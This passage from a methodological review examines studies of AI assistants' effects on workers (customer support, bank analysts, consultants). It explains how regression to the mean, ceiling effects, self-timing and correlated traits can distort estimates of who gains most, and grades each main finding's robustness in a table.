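|---|---|---|
| Share of chats in which they used the assistant | 39.3% | 18.3% |
| Time saved identifying the problem, from having access | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Time saved identifying the problem, from using it | 15.5% | 16.7% |
| Change in customer rating (1 to 5), from having access | +0.81 | −0.28 |

The estimated time saving from using the assistant to identify the problem was almost the same for the weakest and strongest workers. Access to the assistant seemed to save the weakest much more time at this stage, but they used it about twice as often. However, using it shortened the whole chat by 13.8% for the weakest fifth and made no clear difference for the strongest.

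An employer deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know the effect of giving staff access, because some won't use it, while a researcher asking whether a trait makes the tool more useful needs to know the effect of using it. These effects can differ a lot when many people with access don't use the tool. In Chen and Bao's study of law students, at most 41% of those with access used the model.

Among workers with the assistant, the average rating of the weakest fifth rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and that of the strongest fifth fell from 4.01 to 3.85. Ni and colleagues used the same ratings to classify workers as weak or strong, so some of this change would have happened without AI. Their regression accounts for changes that affected all workers on a given day, but not for a separate trend among weak or strong workers in the control group.

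The average worker had about 37 ratings before the experiment, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8, so luck would give that worker's average a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 points. Without any help, the weakest fifth should therefore rise by about 0.2 points and the strongest fifth should fall by about the same amount. Workers with few ratings would move further. Luck could account for about a quarter of the weakest workers' gain and more than half of the strongest workers' loss. Comparing each fifth with the same fifth of the control group would show how much of either effect is real.

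### Tests that are too easy

Asking more questions doesn't remove a ceiling effect unless some of them are harder. One way to check for the effect is to divide each person's gain by the largest gain they could have made. Ines gained 10 of the 20 points available to her (50%) and Tom gained 30 of his 50 (60%), so their gains are similar by this measure. The measure is unreliable for people who start near 100%, because one lucky answer can halve the gain that seems available to them.

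A very easy test can also fail to show any differences between people, as the first test for the Irish data task did. Yu and colleagues had the same problem with rare findings, because nearly every radiologist correctly gave them a low probability. The researchers therefore limited their analysis of individual gains to findings present in more than 10% of cases.

### Clocks and graders

Self-recorded times can mislead on long tasks as well as short ones. After the Irish trial, participants told Fitzpatrick and colleagues that they had explored the chatbot and checked its answers instead of finishing as fast as they could. They therefore spent some of their time with AI satisfying their curiosity, and that time would shrink in daily use. The tools also went down occasionally, for up to three hours at a time, and the researchers don't know how that affected the results.

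Regression to the mean can also affect measurements of time saved. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes, save the most time for doctors who were slow at documentation. This may be because slow doctors have more time to save, but a doctor who had an unusually slow month before getting the tool would speed up anyway. The review also reports that in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer-support agents, the same person gained more from AI on rare problems than on familiar ones, which differences between people can't explain.

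Graders can reward length even when grading is blind, as they did on the yes-or-no questions in the Irish documents trial. Marking facts separately from presentation would prevent this, as would telling everyone how much detail to include.

The choice of measure also affected the result at Alibaba. Customers rated service more highly when workers used the assistant, but they came back with the same problem within three days just as often.

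### Traits that come together

Researchers can measure a gain accurately and still credit it to the wrong trait, because people who know a subject well may also be older, more senior or less interested in AI. If two traits have a correlation of *r*, a study needs about 1/(1 − *r*²) times as many people to estimate their separate effects as precisely as if the traits were unrelated. Among Anand and Idan's students, AI competence had a correlation of 0.46 with the first test of subject knowledge, which adds about a quarter to the number needed. The three bank analysts' two quiz scores have a correlation of −0.87, and a larger study with the same correlation would need about four times as many people.

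Researchers can reduce this problem by recruiting people with unusual combinations of subject knowledge and AI skill, such as specialists who rarely use AI and newcomers who use it well. They can also change one trait in a randomly chosen half of the participants, for example by giving them a course on the subject.

### Checking the findings on analysts

Regression to the mean probably explains little of the difference between the bank analysts' accuracy gains, because Botti and colleagues had 33 to 72 solo answers from each person. Luck accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in the three solo scores. It probably made B's score about 3 points too low and C's about 2 points too high, which would explain only about 5 of the 48 points between their gains.

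B's 35-point gain with unchecked AI also can't come from seeing questions twice. Subtracting 3 points for luck and about 5 for B's uneven share of hard questions leaves a gain of 27 points, with a margin of error of about 21.

The difference in time is even clearer. A saved 3.8 minutes more per question than C, and chance variation between questions would typically move either analyst's solo average by only 0.3 to 0.4 minutes. A's timekeeping habits or harder banks could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

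The table applies the same checks to the other main findings.

| Finding | What the check shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst B became more accurate with the bank chatbot | Known errors explain only part of the gain | Holds up |
| Analyst A saved more time than analyst C | The difference is far larger than luck would produce | Holds up |
| GPT-4 improved consultants' work on the shoe task and made them worse on the brand case | Access was random, and the brand case had a right answer | Holds up for those tasks |
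| Competent coders gained less than non-coders on statistics | Coding experience is not a noisy first score, but coders had less to gain | Holds up |
| AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people writing a business email | Education doesn't change between tests, and the ceiling effect was small | Holds up |
| Analyst C became less accurate with the chatbot | The loss is within the margin of error | Doubtful |
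| B gained most because of skill with AI | Three people with opposite traits can't show this | Doubtful |
| Weaker Irish staff gained more from the documents chatbot | The margin of error is almost three times the difference | Doubtful |
| Below-average consultants improved most on the shoe task | The comparison has no control group split the same way | Doubtful |
| Subject knowledge explains why IG's marketers wrote better with AI than its technologists | Occupation also reflects other skills and interests | Doubtful |
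| Senior patent lawyers learned more from an assistant than juniors | The comparison includes only 24 juniors | Doubtful |
| Busy financial analysts lost accuracy with AI | The data show who cited FactSet, not who used its AI | Doubtful |
| Apprentices who rated their AI literacy highly gained more | The registration doesn't show whether the ratings came before the tasks | Cannot be checked |
| Experts gain more or less than novices from directing an AI agent | Ma and colleagues had no group without the agent | Cannot be checked |
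| Structured guidance raises the gain in literature reviews | Analysis Group has published no scores or times | Cannot be checked |

Riedl and Weidmann's finding that AI helps weaker people more on general questions also holds up, because their model separates luck from ability. Its estimates imply that people gain 0.6 to 0.8 units less on the log-odds scale for each extra unit of solo ability. The range depends on whether the correlation between solo ability and ability with AI is 0.64 or 0.34, and assumes that people's abilities vary equally widely in both cases.

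The consultants' improvements on the shoe task, 43% for those below average and 17% for the others, are also hard to compare because they are percentages of different starting scores. A one-point improvement is 25% for someone who starts at 4 out of 10 but about 17% for someone who starts at 6, so weaker people appear to gain more even when everyone improves by the same number of points.

Researchers could answer some open questions about the bank task without a new experiment. If Botti and colleagues published each analyst's answers and usage records, others could run these checks on individual analysts.
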